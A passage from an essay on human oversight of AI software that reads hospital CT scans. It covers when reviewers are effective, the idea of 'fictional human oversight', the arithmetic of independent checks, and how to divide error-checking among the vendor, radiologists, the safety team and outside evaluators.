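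Their paper argues from other people's research and does not test the package it recommends. It acknowledges that some of the measures have drawbacks. Users may dislike interfaces that slow them down, and recording how long people take to review outputs is a form of workplace surveillance.

The obvious reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that only users see the case at hand. A radiologist may know that the patient fell down the stairs this morning, but the software company won't. They largely accept this. They argue that no test before release can cover everything a flexible agent might do, so someone has to judge its actions while it runs.

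The two positions are compatible if users still judge the case and others make that judgment possible. Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce risk. These conditions offer a way to divide the work. The hospital influences all four, and a radiologist can't meet them alone if it allows 30 seconds per scan, doesn't supply the patient's history, schedules 12-hour shifts and pays by the number of scans read.

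In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term *fictional human oversight* for arrangements in which a reviewer exists on paper but cannot in practice judge independently. They recommend testing whether reviewers can do so, for example by measuring how long they have for each case, how many planted errors they detect and whether they can change the result.

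An organization should include a check in its safety calculation only after the check has passed such a test. If a hospital relies on three independent checkers who each catch 70% of errors, it expects about 11 of 400 errors to get through. If one of the three actually catches nothing, 36 get through. Knowing this would make the hospital safer, because it could give that reviewer more time or spend the money on something else.

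### Giving each checker different errors to find

Checks add up best when people look for different errors. Suppose 240 of the software's 400 errors a year are visible on the scan, 80 are detectable only from the patient's records, and 80 come from a faulty scanner setting that shows up only in pooled results. Three radiologists who each catch 70% of what is visible on the scan will miss about 6 of those errors and all 160 of the others, leaving 166. If one person reads the scan, another checks the records and a third monitors the scanner, and each deals with 70% of their own kind of error, only 120 remain.

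The hospital should then add a second check where the most errors are left. In this example, 72 of the remaining 120 are visible on the scan, so a second radiologist who caught 70% of those would bring the total down to about 70. For the CT software, the work could be divided as follows:

| Checker | Errors to look for | What to tell the others |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Weaknesses that take thousands of scans to detect | Which patients and scanners its tests barely covered |
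| Radiologist | Results that don't fit this scan or this patient | Which scans lacked a history or earlier images |
| Senior radiologist | Errors in cases where the software and the radiologist agreed | Which kinds of scan the audit left out |
| Hospital safety team | Rising error rates by scanner, software version or shift | Which errors its logs can't record |
| Outside evaluator | Faults in the company's and the hospital's evidence | Which claims it accepted without testing |

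The senior radiologist concentrates on cases where the software and the first radiologist agree, because a disagreement has already prompted someone to look again. When both miss a faint bleed, nothing in the ordinary workflow draws attention to it. The senior radiologist should still sample some disagreements, in case the first radiologist often resolves them wrongly.

The last column matters because people can't cover a gap they don't know about. If the company tested its software on very few children, the hospital should include children's scans in its own test, and until it has results, radiologists should read those scans as if they had no software. Each gap also needs someone responsible for it. Otherwise the radiologist and the safety team could both read that the software has barely been tested on children, and each assume the other is dealing with it.

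Checkers should pass on what they didn't check more readily than what they concluded. A note such as "movement blurred the back of the skull, and no earlier scan was available" helps the next person decide where to look. If they read "two people have checked this scan and found nothing", they may relax, as the second checkers did in Cymek and Manzey's experiment. The senior radiologist can see the first radiologist's conclusion after recording their own, or immediately in an emergency, when waiting could do more harm than anchoring.

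These notes go out of date. If the company retrains its software and no longer tests it on an older scanner, a hospital with last year's list will think the company still tests it on that scanner. Each software update should come with a new list of what the company didn't test, and the hospital should decide who will check those things before it switches the update on.
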